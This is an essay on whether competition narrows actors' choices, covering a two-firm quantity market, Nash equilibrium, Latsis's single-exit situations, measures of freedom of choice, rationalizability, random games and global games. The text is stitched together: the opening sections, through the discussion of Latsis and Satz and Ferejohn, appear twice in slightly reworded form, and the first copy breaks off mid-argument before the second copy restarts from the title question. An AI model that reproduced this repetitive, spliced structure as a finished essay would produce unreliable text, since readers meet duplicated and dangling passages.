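# Whether competition and strategic interaction narrow the choices actors have

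## What does it mean for competition to narrow an actor's choices?

When firms set prices, parties write platforms or armies move troops, how well each does depends partly on what others do. Economists call this strategic interaction, and game theory is the mathematics of it. Competition can narrow an actor's choices in one sense of the word while leaving them unchanged, or even widening them, in another. The sense therefore matters a good deal in judging a popular lesson from game theory, that rivalry leaves rivals little to decide. According to that lesson, each side works out what the other will do, only a few moves do well against it, and anyone who makes a different move loses.

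### A market with one firm, then two

In game theory, a game has players, a list of strategies (plans of action) for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number for how good the result is for that player. In the example that follows, it is profit.

Suppose the price in a market equals 120 minus total output, and an extra unit costs nothing to make. A monopolist that sells q units earns q × (120 − q). Its profit is largest at q = 60, where the price is 60 and the profit is 3,600.

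Now a second firm enters and sells r units. The first firm's profit becomes q × (120 − q − r), which is highest when it sells 60 − r/2. This output is its best reply to r. A best reply is the action that gives an actor the best result, given what the others do or what it believes they will do. A firm that expects its rival to sell 20 should sell 50, and one that expects 60 should sell 30. The only output that is a best reply to itself is 40, the solution to q = 60 − q/2. When both firms sell 40, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600.

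That pair of outputs is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. It is easy to check. Against a rival selling 40, a firm that sells 41 earns 1,599 and a firm that sells 30 earns 1,500. (The second figure is worth remembering. Being a quarter below the best output costs the firm about 6% of its profit.)

Some outputs are a mistake whatever the rival does. Selling 90 always earns 900 + 30r less than selling 60. This assumes that the price formula holds even below zero, where the firm pays people to take the goods away. Game theorists call 90 a dominated strategy because another strategy earns more whatever the others do. Every output above 60 is also dominated.

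A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. A penalty taker in football has a reason to do this, because a goalkeeper would soon learn to stop someone who always shot to the left. A firm in the market above has no such reason. If its rival sells 40 and it tosses a coin to decide whether to sell 30 or 50, it earns 1,500 whichever way the coin lands.

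### Four sets that could shrink

Someone who says that competition narrows choices might have any of these in mind:

- Feasible options are the actions an actor is able to take, whatever they would cost. The second firm's arrival does nothing to them. The first firm's machines can still turn out 10 units or 100.
- Rationalizable strategies are the ones that are a best reply to some belief consistent with everyone being rational and knowing that everyone is. In the two-firm market, striking out bad replies over and over leaves only 40.
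- Survivable options are the actions an actor can take and still cover its costs or stay in the contest.
- The outcomes that can arise are the combinations of everybody's actions, with the prices and profits that go with them.

If each firm in the example must also pay a fixed rent of 1,200, a firm whose rival sells 40 can cover the rent by selling anything from 20 to 60. At a rent of 1,500, the range narrows to 30 to 50. At 1,600, the firm must sell exactly 40, and selling 39 would put it out of business. The equilibrium output is 40 in all three cases, so calculating the equilibrium doesn't show how far a firm can depart from it and still survive.

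A rival's entry narrows the range of outputs at which a firm can survive, leaves its feasible options unchanged, and increases the number of possible outcomes. With rent at 1,200, a lone firm can stay in business by selling anywhere from roughly 11 to 109 units, but if a rival sells 40, the firm must sell between 20 and 60. A lone firm that sells 60 units always gets a price of 60. With a rival in the market, it could get any price from 60 down to zero, depending on how much the rival sells.

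Removing options can even increase the number that are rationalizable. Suppose only two sizes of plant are feasible, one that makes 20 units and one that makes 60. If the rival builds small, a large plant earns 2,400 and a small one 1,600. If the rival builds large, a small plant earns 800 and a large one nothing. Each size is the best reply to the other, so both are rationalizable, whereas only one output was rationalizable when firms could choose from a continuous range.

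This also applies outside markets. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, describes a man who walks in the forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still walk there, but he now risks being shot. He may well stay at home and feel that the law has reduced his freedom, though it removed none of his options. Bervoets also describes a patient in a country that allows only traditional medicine. When the law changes to let doctors practise modern medicine too, the patient gains without getting any new option of his own.

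### Situations with a single exit

The philosopher Spiro Latsis introduced the terms for the strong version of the thesis in a 1972 article, *Situational determinism in economics*. According to Mäki (2006), in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, the standard theory of the firm defines the firm's situation so tightly that only one course of action is open to it. Latsis called this a single-exit situation. In this theory, it makes no difference who runs the firm, how they think or what happens inside it, because anyone in that position would do the same. The firm only reacts to its situation, so an entrepreneur has nothing to decide.

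Economists used single-exit models before the models had that name. Langlois (1985), in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation*, traces the method's arrival in economics to Ludwig von Mises, who wanted models with definite results but also believed in free will. A single-exit model seems to allow both. The agent may do whatever he likes, but only one course is reasonable, so the economist can predict what he will do without examining his motives. Karl Popper extended the method to social science in general, which he thought should analyse the "logic of the situation" that people are in.

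Debra Satz and John Ferejohn made a related argument in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). Rational choice theory explains behavior by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends. Most philosophers read it as a psychological theory, often an implausible one, but Satz and Ferejohn thought it could work without the psychology. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they argued that the theory works best when an actor's surroundings explain its behavior. The theory of the firm predicts profit-seeking whatever the managers want or believe. Political parties are easier to predict than individual voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk because their position makes anything else too dangerous. In such cases, different individuals in the same position would produce the same pattern, and we can infer an actor's interests from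 its position. Satz and Ferejohn concluded that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

In the terms used above, this is mostly a claim about survivable options, and it is conditional. Satz and Ferejohn say where a theory works best but leave open how much of social life is like that, and they warn against building a general human psychology from these tightly constrained cases. Protevi worries that people will come to see conduct that doesn't fit the theory as a defect, and will tighten institutions until the "rational" behaviour appears. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the international relations scholars Nexon and Jackson point out that political scientists use theories that treat the actor as independent of its surroundings at the moment of decision, yet do most of their explaining by describing those surroundings.

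Latsis thought situational determinism was a research programme in decline, though he can be mistaken for a supporter of it. He was a student of Imre Lakatos, who judged a programme by whether each new theory in it yields predictions that the last one didn't. Latsis looked at the step from perfect competition, where all firms sell the same product, to monopolistic competition, where their products differ, and found no new predictions. He preferred a rival programme, economic behaviouralism, which studies how firms actually decide when they have more than one reasonable option. But Mäki reports that Latsis granted that the older programme could answer some questions that behaviouralism could not.

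That criticism has held up only in part. Mäki notes that monopolistic competition later became very productive in the study of trade and growth, so it might now deserve a kinder verdict, while the rise of behavioural economics is much what Latsis had hoped for. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, agrees with critics that Latsis's case for the alternative was inconsistent with Lakatos's own method, but still finds the distinction useful for showing how much economists want deterministic models, "at least up to a probability distribution". The qualification covers mixed strategies, where a theory can fix how often a penalty taker shoots left without determining the direction of any particular kick.

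Two further objections seem to me more damaging than the one about novel predictions, or at any rate more relevant to rivalry.

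## What does it mean for competition to narrow an actor's choices?

When firms set prices, parties write platforms or armies move troops, how well each does depends partly on what others do. Economists call this strategic interaction, and game theory is the mathematics of it. One popular lesson from game theory is that rivalry leaves the rivals little to decide, because each side works out what the other will do, only a few moves work against that, and anyone who makes a different move loses. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what "choices" means, since competition can shrink an actor's choices in one sense while leaving them unchanged or even enlarging them in another.

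### A market with one firm, then two

In game theory, a game has players, a list of strategies (plans of action) for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. In the example that follows, it is profit.

Suppose the price in a market equals 120 minus total output, and an extra unit costs nothing to make. If only one firm is in the market and it sells q units, it earns q × (120 − q). Its profit is highest at q = 60, where the price is 60 and the profit is 3,600.

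Now a second firm arrives and sells r units. The first firm's profit becomes q × (120 − q − r), and the output that maximises it is 60 − r/2. This is the firm's best reply to r, meaning the action with the highest payoff given the others' actions, or given a belief about them. A firm that expects its rival to sell 20 should sell 50, and one that expects 60 should sell 30. The only output that is a best reply to itself is 40, the solution to q = 60 − q/2. When both firms sell 40, the price is 40 and each earns 1,600.

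That pair of outputs is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. It is easy to check. Against a rival selling 40, a firm that sells 41 earns 1,599 and a firm that sells 30 earns 1,500. (So a firm that undershoots the best output by a quarter gives up only about 6% of its profit.)

Some outputs are a mistake whatever the rival does. Selling 90 always earns 900 + 30r less than selling 60, provided the price formula still applies below zero, where the firm pays people to take the goods away. Game theorists call selling 90 a dominated strategy because another strategy earns more whatever the other players do. Every other output above 60 is also dominated by selling 60.

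A player can also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. A penalty taker in football has a reason to do this, because a goalkeeper would soon learn to stop someone who always shot to the left. A firm in the market above has no such reason. If it tosses a coin to choose between selling 30 and selling 50 against a rival selling 40, it earns 1,500 whichever way the coin lands.

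### Four sets that could shrink

Someone who says that competition narrows choices might have any of these in mind:

- Feasible options are the actions an actor is able to take, whatever they would cost. The second firm's arrival does nothing to them. The first firm's machines can still turn out 10 units or 100.
- Rationalizable strategies are the ones that are a best reply to some belief consistent with everyone being rational and knowing that everyone is. In the two-firm market, striking out bad replies over and over leaves only 40.
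- Survivable options are the actions an actor can take and still cover its costs or stay in the contest.
- The outcomes that can arise are the combinations of everybody's actions, with the prices and profits that go with them.

If each firm in the example must also pay a rent of 1,200 regardless of how much it sells, its survivable options are the outputs that cover the rent. Against a rival selling 40, these run from 20 to 60. At a rent of 1,500 the range is 30 to 50, and at 1,600 only an output of 40 is enough. The equilibrium is the same in all three cases, so knowing it isn't enough to determine which other outputs a firm could choose and still survive.

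Entry shrinks the set of outputs that keep a firm afloat, leaves its feasible options unchanged, and expands the set of possible outcomes. With the rent at 1,200, a lone firm can stay afloat selling anything from roughly 11 to 109 units, while a firm facing a rival selling 40 must sell between 20 and 60. When the firm was alone, selling 60 units always meant a price of 60, but with a rival the price can be anywhere from 60 down to zero, depending on how much the rival sells.

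Removing options can even increase the number that are rationalizable. Suppose that, for engineering reasons, each firm can build only a small plant that makes 20 units or a large one that makes 60. If the rival builds small, a large plant earns 2,400 and a small one 1,600. If the rival builds large, a small plant earns 800 and a large one nothing. Each size is the best reply to the other, so both are rationalizable, whereas only one output was when firms could choose from a continuous range.

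The same applies outside markets. *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006) describes a man who walks in the forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He can still walk there, but a hunter might now shoot him. He may well stay at home and feel that the law has taken away some of his freedom, though it removed none of his options. Bervoets also describes a patient in a country that allows only traditional medicine. When a new law lets doctors practise modern medicine too, the patient gains without getting any new option of his own.

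### Situations with a single exit

The philosopher Spiro Latsis introduced the terms for the strong version of the thesis in a 1972 article, *Situational determinism in economics*. As Mäki (2006) explains in *Method and Appraisal in Economics, 1976-2006*, the standard theory of the firm specifies the firm's situation so tightly that only one course of action is open to it. Latsis called this a single-exit situation. In this theory, what happens inside the firm, including who runs it and how they think, makes no difference because anyone in that position would do the same. The firm only reacts to its situation, so an entrepreneur has nothing to decide.

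The method predates its name. Langlois (1985), in *Rationality, institutions, and explanation*, traces its arrival in economics to Ludwig von Mises, who wanted models with definite results but also believed in free will. A single-exit model seems to allow both. The agent is free to do whatever he likes, but only one course is reasonable, so the economist can predict what he will do without examining his motives. Karl Popper extended this approach to social science in general, which he thought should analyse the "logic of the situation" that people are in.

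Debra Satz and John Ferejohn made a related argument in *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994). Rational choice theory explains conduct by assuming that people choose the best means to their ends, and most philosophers read it as a psychological theory, often an implausible one. Satz and Ferejohn thought the theory did not need the psychology. According to Protevi's (2016) *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, they argued that it works best when an actor's surroundings explain its behavior. The theory of the firm predicts profit-seeking whatever the managers want or believe. Political parties are easier to predict than individual voters. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk because a loss could be disastrous in their position. In such cases, replacing the individuals would leave the pattern unchanged, and an actor's interests can be inferred from its position. Satz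 and Ferejohn concluded that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained".

In the terms used above, this is mostly a claim about survivable options, and it is conditional. Satz and Ferejohn say where a theory works best, which leaves open how much of social life is like that, and they warn against building a general human psychology out of these tightly constrained cases. Protevi worries that people will come to see conduct that doesn't fit the theory as a defect, and will tighten institutions until the "rational" behaviour appears. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the international relations scholars Nexon and Jackson find it odd that political scientists use theories that treat the actor as independent of its surroundings at the moment of decision, but then do most of their explaining by describing those surroundings.

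Latsis thought situational determinism was degenerating as a research programme. He was a student of Imre Lakatos, who judged a programme by whether each new theory in it yields predictions that the last one didn't. Latsis found no new predictions in the step from perfect competition, where all firms sell the same product, to monopolistic competition, where their products differ. He preferred a rival programme, economic behaviouralism, which studies how firms actually decide when several courses of action are open to them. But Mäki reports that Latsis granted that economists could answer some questions with the older programme that they could not answer with behaviouralism.

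Later developments only partly support that criticism. Mäki notes that monopolistic competition later became very productive in the study of trade and growth, so it might now deserve a kinder verdict, while the rise of behavioural economics is largely what Latsis had hoped for. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, agrees with critics that Latsis's case for the alternative was inconsistent with Lakatos's own method, but still finds the distinction useful for showing how much economists want deterministic models, "at least up to a probability distribution". That qualification allows for mixed strategies, where a theory can determine how often a penalty taker shoots left without determining the direction of any particular kick.

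A different weakness is probably more serious when firms are rivals. Mäki lists independent decisions by firms among the fixed assumptions of the programme that Latsis examined. Under that assumption, no firm has to predict what another will do. The purest single-exit case is something like a wheat farmer who takes the market price as given, and it involves no strategic interaction. When a firm has a rival, its circumstances alone no longer determine what it should do. Its best output is 60 − r/2, where r is the output its rival chooses. In the market with two plant sizes, a firm has two exits even though demand and costs are fixed. Its belief about the rival closes one of them, and that belief also needs explaining.

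Langlois objects, on different grounds, that the modeller gets a unique rational course only by specifying in advance what the agent wants and which means it has, and that this specification is arbitrary. The figure of 40, for example, depends on the two firms choosing quantities. If the same firms, with the same customers and zero costs, set prices instead, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price reaches zero. A real firm may also have some say in whether it competes on quantity or price, and neither calculation covers that.

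Langlois also discusses an analogy that Herbert Simon, an economist who studied the limits of human reasoning, used to show how far such arguments reach. Predicting where molasses will settle in a motionless bowl requires knowing the bowl's shape and little about molasses, but predicting how it moves on the way there requires knowing a good deal about molasses. Single-exit reasoning is about where things settle. Langlois nonetheless thinks Simon overrated the need for psychology, because customs and institutions reduce an agent's problem to a manageable size.

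### Does a ruinous option count as a choice?

The firm from the earlier example, with a rent of 1,600 and a rival selling 40, can sell 30, but it will then miss the rent by 100 and close. Economists and philosophers who try to measure freedom differ considerably on whether this firm has a choice about how much to sell.

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu 1990) starts from three axioms that look harmless. Any two situations with a single option offer equal freedom, namely none. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more. Since {a} and {b} offer equal freedom, so do {a, c} and {b, c}, and by the same step so do {b, c} and {b, d}. Repeating this step for larger sets shows that freedom depends only on the number of options, with more options always giving more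 freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle naive. If freedom is measured this way, the firm with one survivable output is as free as it was before it had a rival, and an option to go bankrupt counts as much as an option to get rich.

The obvious fix is to weigh the options by how good they are. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, compares counting with two alternatives: ranking sets by their best option under a single preference, and ranking them under several preferences the chooser might have. Judged by the best option, entry hurts the firm badly, because its best attainable profit before rent falls from 3,600 to 1,600. The loss is less severe under several preferences, since an owner who might come to care about market share or a short working week has a use for outputs other than 40. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom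 of Choice*, proposes a related condition. If freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, a set offers some of that value when rational people may differ over which option is best. The firm's outputs don't meet this condition as long as everyone agrees that the firm exists to make money. The article *Freedom and Opportunity* objects to all such weighing on the grounds that the measures differ only in their moral standards for how good the alternatives should be, which is a separate question from what freedom is. That objection seems right about the word "freedom", but it doesn't help the firm much.

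Both approaches assume that the chooser is given a list of options. Pattanaik himself showed in 1994 that such lists lose their clear meaning when people interact, because one person's choice changes what another can get (recounted in Rommeswinkel 2021, *Measuring Freedom in Games*). Several writers therefore use game forms, which specify players, strategies and outcomes but not preferences. Bervoets compares game forms either by the best outcome a person could reach or by the best outcome the person can guarantee. For a lone firm, both measures give a profit of 3,600 before rent. With a rival, the best possible profit is still 3,600, if the rival sells nothing, but the guaranteed profit is zero, because the rival might flood the market.

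Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, instead define a person's menu as the set of outcomes that person can bring about given what the others have actually done. A voter whose vote would tip the result has the menu {Yes, No}, and any other voter has a menu of one. Their theorems cover only procedures in which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. The market is not such a procedure, but the idea carries over. The firm can bring about any price from 120 down when it is alone, but only from 80 down when a rival sells 40. Basteck and Lojkine also distinguish freedom from welfare, since the slave of a benevolent master may live well, and from power over others. Each firm here has considerable power over the other, because every unit it sells lowers the price its rival gets by one.

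An outcome can be stable without anyone being unfree. Amartya Sen and Allan Gibbard found a tension between individual freedom and outcomes that are both stable and Pareto-optimal (nobody could do better without someone else doing worse). In *Negative Freedom and the Liberal Paradoxes*, van Hees (2000) defines negative freedom in game-theoretic terms and finds game forms that give everyone a minimal amount of it and still guarantee such outcomes.

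The hardest case for all these measures is an option that is open, ruinous and occasionally taken. Rommeswinkel models the buses of Montgomery, Alabama, in the early 1950s. By law, no passenger had to give up a seat to another. In practice, drivers told black passengers to stand for white ones, and a woman who refused risked arrest and the loss of her job. Counting options would give her two, yielding and refusing, though very few refused. Rommeswinkel's measure uses how often people in a given role take each action and how much their action reveals about what then happens to them. If half the firms in a market sold 30 and half sold 50 against a steady 40, the measure would give one bit of freedom. If all sold 40, it would give zero, whether they all preferred to sell 40 or would have been ruined by selling any other amount.

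Dowding and van Hees, in *Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom*, suggest that an account of unfreedom may have to include the intentions of whoever imposes the constraint. Intention distinguishes the two cases rather well, even though both may leave equally few survivable options. The driver who calls the police means to stop the passenger, while the rival firm that sells 40 need not intend to constrain anyone.

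It is safest to keep ruinous options in the set of feasible choices and remove them only from the set of survivable ones. On December 1, 1955, Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat, and the police arrested her. The boycott that followed led to a change in the segregation rules. An analyst who had excluded refusal as no real choice would have missed the action that led to this change.

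## How much can a player rule out by reasoning about a rival's reasoning?

A firm's best output depends on what it expects its rival to sell, and some expectations are hard to defend. Suppose the rival would earn more by selling 60 units than 90, no matter how much the firm itself sells. A careful firm then stops expecting the rival to sell 90, and drops any plan of its own that made sense only under that expectation. It can repeat this reasoning from the rival's side, and so on, a process game theorists call iterated elimination. How far this narrows the choice depends a good deal on the number of players, what they know about one another and how the game is set up.

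### Two firms, then three

In the market from the previous section, a firm's best reply is 60 minus half of what its rival sells, so a rational firm sells between 0 and 60.

If each firm also knows that the other is rational, it expects the rival to sell at most 60, so its own best reply is at least 30 and the range narrows to 30 to 60. If each firm knows that the other has reasoned this way, it expects the rival to sell at least 30 and so sells at most 45 itself. Further steps narrow the range to 37.5 to 45, then 37.5 to 41.25. In *Rationalizability*, Battigalli (2023) sets out the general two-firm case, in which odd steps lower the top of the range, even steps raise the bottom, and both ends close in on the equilibrium. Here each step halves the range, so ten steps leave a gap of about 0.12, and only 40 survives if the steps continue indefinitely. A game is dominance solvable when elimination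 leaves each player with one strategy.

A firm gets most of the benefit from the first few steps of reasoning. After three steps, it will sell between 30 and 45 units. If its rival sells 40, the worst choice in that range reduces the firm's profit by 100 from a possible 1,600.

Adding a third firm stops this narrowing after the first step. Each firm's best reply is now 60 minus half of its two rivals' combined output. The first step still leaves outputs from 0 to 60. But if both rivals sell 60, the best reply to their combined 120 is zero, so the second step removes nothing. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, proved that with three or more firms in a market of this kind, every output from zero up to the monopoly output stays defensible. There is still only one equilibrium, in which each firm sells 30 at a price of 30 and earns 900.

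One of the three firms, A, can justify selling 60 if it expects the other two, B and C, to sell nothing. A thinks B will sell nothing because it thinks B expects A and C to sell 60 each. A thinks B expects this because B believes that A and C each expect their rivals to sell nothing, and the same reasoning can repeat without end. These beliefs are strange, and Bernheim grants that extreme outputs may need improbable conjectures, but no firm acts irrationally or expects another firm to.

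Reasoning about rivals narrows a firm's choices when there are two firms but not when there are three, because the uncertainty about each rival adds up. Suppose a firm knows only that each rival's output lies within a range 20 units wide. With one rival, the firm's best reply lies within a range of 10, because it changes by half as much as the rival's output. With two rivals, their total output lies within a range of 40, so the firm's best reply lies within a range of 20, as wide as the range it started with for each rival.

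Adding the third firm therefore expands the set of rationalizable outputs from a single value to everything between 0 and 60. It also makes it much harder for firms to survive. If each firm pays a rent of 1,200 and a firm's two rivals sell 30 each, that firm can earn at most 900 before rent, so no output would keep it in business.

In Bernheim's market, the number of sellers grows while the number of buyers stays fixed, and every unit costs the same to make. Borgers and Janssen (1995), in *On the Dominance Solvability of Large Cournot Games*, let the number of buyers grow too, and assume that each extra unit costs a firm more to make than the last. They prove that in a large enough market, elimination leaves a single outcome exactly when the price swings in a textbook model called the cobweb die out from every starting point. In that model, farmers plant according to last year's price, so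 a high price brings a large crop, which lowers the price and leads to a small crop the year after. The swings die out if supply responds to price less strongly than demand does.

Suppose each new firm brings its own group of buyers, who together buy 120 units minus one for each unit of price. If a firm's qth unit costs 2q to make, each step of elimination cuts the range by more than half, however many firms there are. If the qth unit costs only q/2, elimination still finds the single answer with five firms, but with six it stops narrowing the range after the first step. When production is free, as in the original example, the same happens at three firms, whether or not new firms bring buyers. Whether elimination leaves a single answer in a crowded market or rules out almost nothing therefore depends on the cost curve.

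So far, the firms have chosen without seeing one another's choices. Bernheim shows that when players move in turn, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two endings, a mild extra assumption leaves each of them with one plan. The assumption is that everyone expects everyone to choose well at every later point, including points they did not expect to reach. The last player's decision is then predictable, which makes the one before it predictable, and so on back to the start. When the three firms choose at the same time, each can defend any output from 0 to 60. If they choose in turn, this backward reasoning leaves only 60 for the first, 30 for the second and 15 for the third.

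### What common knowledge of rationality leaves open

Bernheim (1984) and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what follows about a game from the players' rationality and information alone. Both called the answer rationalizability. Bernheim derives it from two premises. The first is that players treat the choices of others as uncertain events and choose what is best given the probabilities they assign to them. The second is that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. He also takes the payoffs to be common knowledge, but doesn't think this assumption matters much. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can justify it by a belief about what the others will do, justify that belief by supposing that the others' choices are sensible given their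 own beliefs, and continue in this way without reaching a contradiction.

None of this requires the players' beliefs to be true. In the earlier example of two firms that must each build a small or large plant, both might build large because each expects the other to build small. Both firms are rational, and this can be common knowledge between them. Yet with two large plants they earn nothing, because each firm's expectation was reasonable but false.

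A game can have exactly one equilibrium and still leave players with other strategies that they can't rule out by reasoning about each other. Bernheim constructs one in which two players have four strategies each. The only equilibrium is for both to play their second strategy, which gives each a payoff of 3. But their first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because they form a cycle in which each is a best reply to the next. Only the fourth strategies can be ruled out. If the players stuck to their first and third strategies and were equally good at outguessing each other, they would average 3.5 each, so both would prefer this to playing the equilibrium.

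Rationalizability can also be more permissive than seems sensible. Bernheim credits Mark Machina with a game in which two people each name a positive whole number, and whoever names the lower one wins a point from the other. The obvious choice is 1, which can never lose, but 50 is also rationalizable because it wins against 51, which wins against 52, and so on. Bernheim rules out every choice but 1 by supposing that each player has a tiny chance of naming any number by mistake. He regards this as an added assumption about what is plausible, since a player who was certain that the other would name 51 could rationally name 50.

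Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave the standard account of what it takes to reach a Nash equilibrium in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other expects. Their expectations then form an equilibrium. In the two-plant case, suppose firm A expects B to build small, and B knows this. Since B also knows that A is rational, B must expect A to build large. B's best reply is to build small, as A expected, so the failure in which both build large can't happen.

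With three or more players the conditions are stricter. Players must start from a common prior, meaning that their beliefs differ only because their information does, and their expectations must also be common knowledge. Together these conditions ensure that any two players expect the same thing of a third. That agreement was missing in the three-firm story, where A thought C would sell nothing but supposed that B thought C would sell 60. Neither of Aumann and Brandenburger's results requires common knowledge of rationality, which is a little surprising. Each player needs to know only that the others are rational, and the more demanding condition is knowing what they expect.

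Bernheim allows that if players talk beforehand and agree on an equilibrium, each can expect the others to stick to it, because nobody gains by breaking the agreement alone. Custom can also create such expectations. In an example he borrows from Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building, so two natives find each other and so do two tourists. But a native and a tourist who each know the other's habit have no obvious place to go. Bernheim concludes that whether people expect an equilibrium is a matter of psychology, and that it may be more realistic to think of them as trying to outsmart one another.

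### How often does elimination work?

The two-firm market may be a lucky case, and one way to find out is to write down games at random and see how many of them elimination can solve. Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021), in *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, did this mathematically. They have an exact formula for games in which one side has two actions and the other has n. The chance that elimination leaves a single outcome is

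3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8 × … × (2n − 1)/2n.

This is 75% when both sides have two actions, about 35% when the larger side has ten, and about 11% when it has a hundred.

To derive the formula, we can rank the larger side's actions from best to worst against the smaller side's first action. An action is dominated if some single other action always beats it, and only a higher-ranked action could do that. The tenth action therefore survives only if it beats all nine above it against the smaller side's second action, which has a 1/10 chance of happening. The smaller side can discard one of its two actions only if the other is better against every survivor, and each extra survivor halves the chance of this. The tenth action thus has a 1/10 chance of halving the chance of a solution, so including it multiplies the overall chance by 19/20. The other terms of the formula arise in the same way.

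When both sides have many actions, Alon, Rudov and Yariv find that the chance of a solution falls much faster. The first step of elimination shows why. With 20 actions on each side, one action dominates another only if it wins 20 separate comparisons, which happens about once in a million tries. There are 760 pairs to test across the two players, so the chance that either has a dominated action is below one in a thousand. The few large games that elimination does solve also tend to need many rounds, so a player would have to count on others to reason through many steps.

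Lopsided games are a partial exception. If one side has two actions and the other a hundred, elimination rarely leaves each side with a single action, but on average only about five of the hundred survive the first round. Alon, Rudov and Yariv show more generally that when one side has far more actions than the other, elimination removes a large share of the actions. A player with many actions, facing a rival with very few, can rule out most of them without considering what the rival is thinking.

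Pei and Takahashi (2019), in *Rationalizable strategies in random games*, count the strategies a player can justify in a symmetric game where each player has n strategies. If players must be certain of what the other will do, the count grows only with the square root of n, so roughly a dozen out of a hundred remain. If players may be uncertain, that count is the lower bound on the number of rationalizable strategies, and the upper bound is the number of strategies that no other single strategy dominates. The actual number can reach either bound, depending on how the payoffs are distributed.

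When payoffs are drawn at random from most familiar distributions, a player with many strategies can usually rule out few or none of them by reasoning about a rival's reasoning. Pei and Takahashi prove that unless payoffs have a very heavy tail of extreme values, the chance that every strategy is rationalizable approaches one as the number of strategies, n, grows. So many strategies survive because a player can be unsure what the rival will do. A middling strategy may never be the best reply to any single action of the rival, yet be the best choice for someone who can't tell which of several actions is coming. These results broadly extend to two players with different payoffs, but not to games with more than two players.

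The results for random games only partly undermine the view that rivalry leaves few options, because the games people actually play are not random. In the two-firm market, each firm has infinitely many possible outputs, but elimination leaves each firm only one, because profit rises and falls smoothly with output and each firm reacts only weakly to the other. Still, the random games show that strategic reasoning does not narrow choices by itself. Narrowing depends on some particular feature of the situation, and anyone who claims that rivals have little choice should be able to identify that feature.

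### Small doubts about the game itself

So far the players have known exactly what game they are playing. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a very slight doubt about this can matter a great deal. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) retells their example, in which two players each decide whether to attack. A player who holds off gets 0. If both attack, each gets θ, which measures how weak the target is. If only one attacks, that player gets θ − 1. Economists have used the model for speculators who attack a currency.

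If θ is 0.4 and this is common knowledge, attacking is the best reply to an attack and holding off is the best reply to holding off, so both actions are rationalizable. But if each player observes θ with a small error of their own, attacking is no longer rationalizable for a player whose reading is 0.4. This holds even though that player is almost sure that θ is close to 0.4, and almost sure that the other player thinks so too.

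A player with a reading clearly below zero holds off, because attacking would lose even if the other player attacked too. If a player's reading is just above zero, the other's is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is roughly a one-half chance that the other holds off. The payoff from attacking is then at most the reading minus one half, which is negative, so this player holds off as well. The same reasoning then applies to a player with a slightly higher reading, and so on up to one half. A second chain of reasoning starts with readings above one, where attacking is worthwhile even alone, and runs down to one half. Below one half everyone holds off, and above it everyone attacks. Economists call such models global games, and they again leave each player only one reasonable choice, with hardly any change to the facts.

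Carlsson and van Damme took this as a reason to select the same action even when there is no noise. At θ = 0.4 that action is holding off, which is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hold off or not. Game theorists call it the risk-dominant action.

But the answer depends on which slight doubt the players have. *Generic Uniqueness of Rationalizable Actions* (Yildiz 2004) discusses a version, worked out with Sergei Izmalkov, in which each player thinks that the other's reading is higher than their own with probability q. The dividing line between holding off and attacking then moves from one half to 1 − q, so at a reading of 0.4, players hold off if q is 0.5 and attack if q is 0.7. When the errors are tiny, this change in q barely changes what anyone believes about θ. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin get a similar result from a public forecast that both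 players see. Weinstein and Yildiz explain that a suitable forecast can push the players either way, even if their private readings are far more accurate, because each knows that the other has seen the forecast.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds in any game with finitely many actions, each of which would be dominant if the payoffs were different enough. For any rationalizable action, some arbitrarily small change in the players' beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one, and it remains so under any further change that is small enough.

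The proof builds on an older example by Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose θ is either 0.4 or −0.4, with equal chances, and only the first player sees which. If it is 0.4, the first player's computer sends a message to the second player's computer. Each computer then answers every message it receives, but each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. A second player who has received nothing thinks it two-thirds likely that θ is negative, and so doesn't attack. A first player who has had no answer thinks it two-thirds likely that the message never arrived, in which case the second player isn't attacking. The first player's expected payoff from attacking is then at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so the first player doesn't attack either. The same reasoning applies however many messages arrive. If −0.4 is replaced with 1.2, a value at which attacking is always right,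 the reasoning reverses at every step, and both players attack after any number of messages.

After fifty messages, the players in both versions know that θ is 0.4, know that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of layers. Through those layers, their knowledge is the same in both versions and the same as it would be under true common knowledge. Yet players in one version do the opposite of players in the other, because of a possibility that both players ruled out much earlier.

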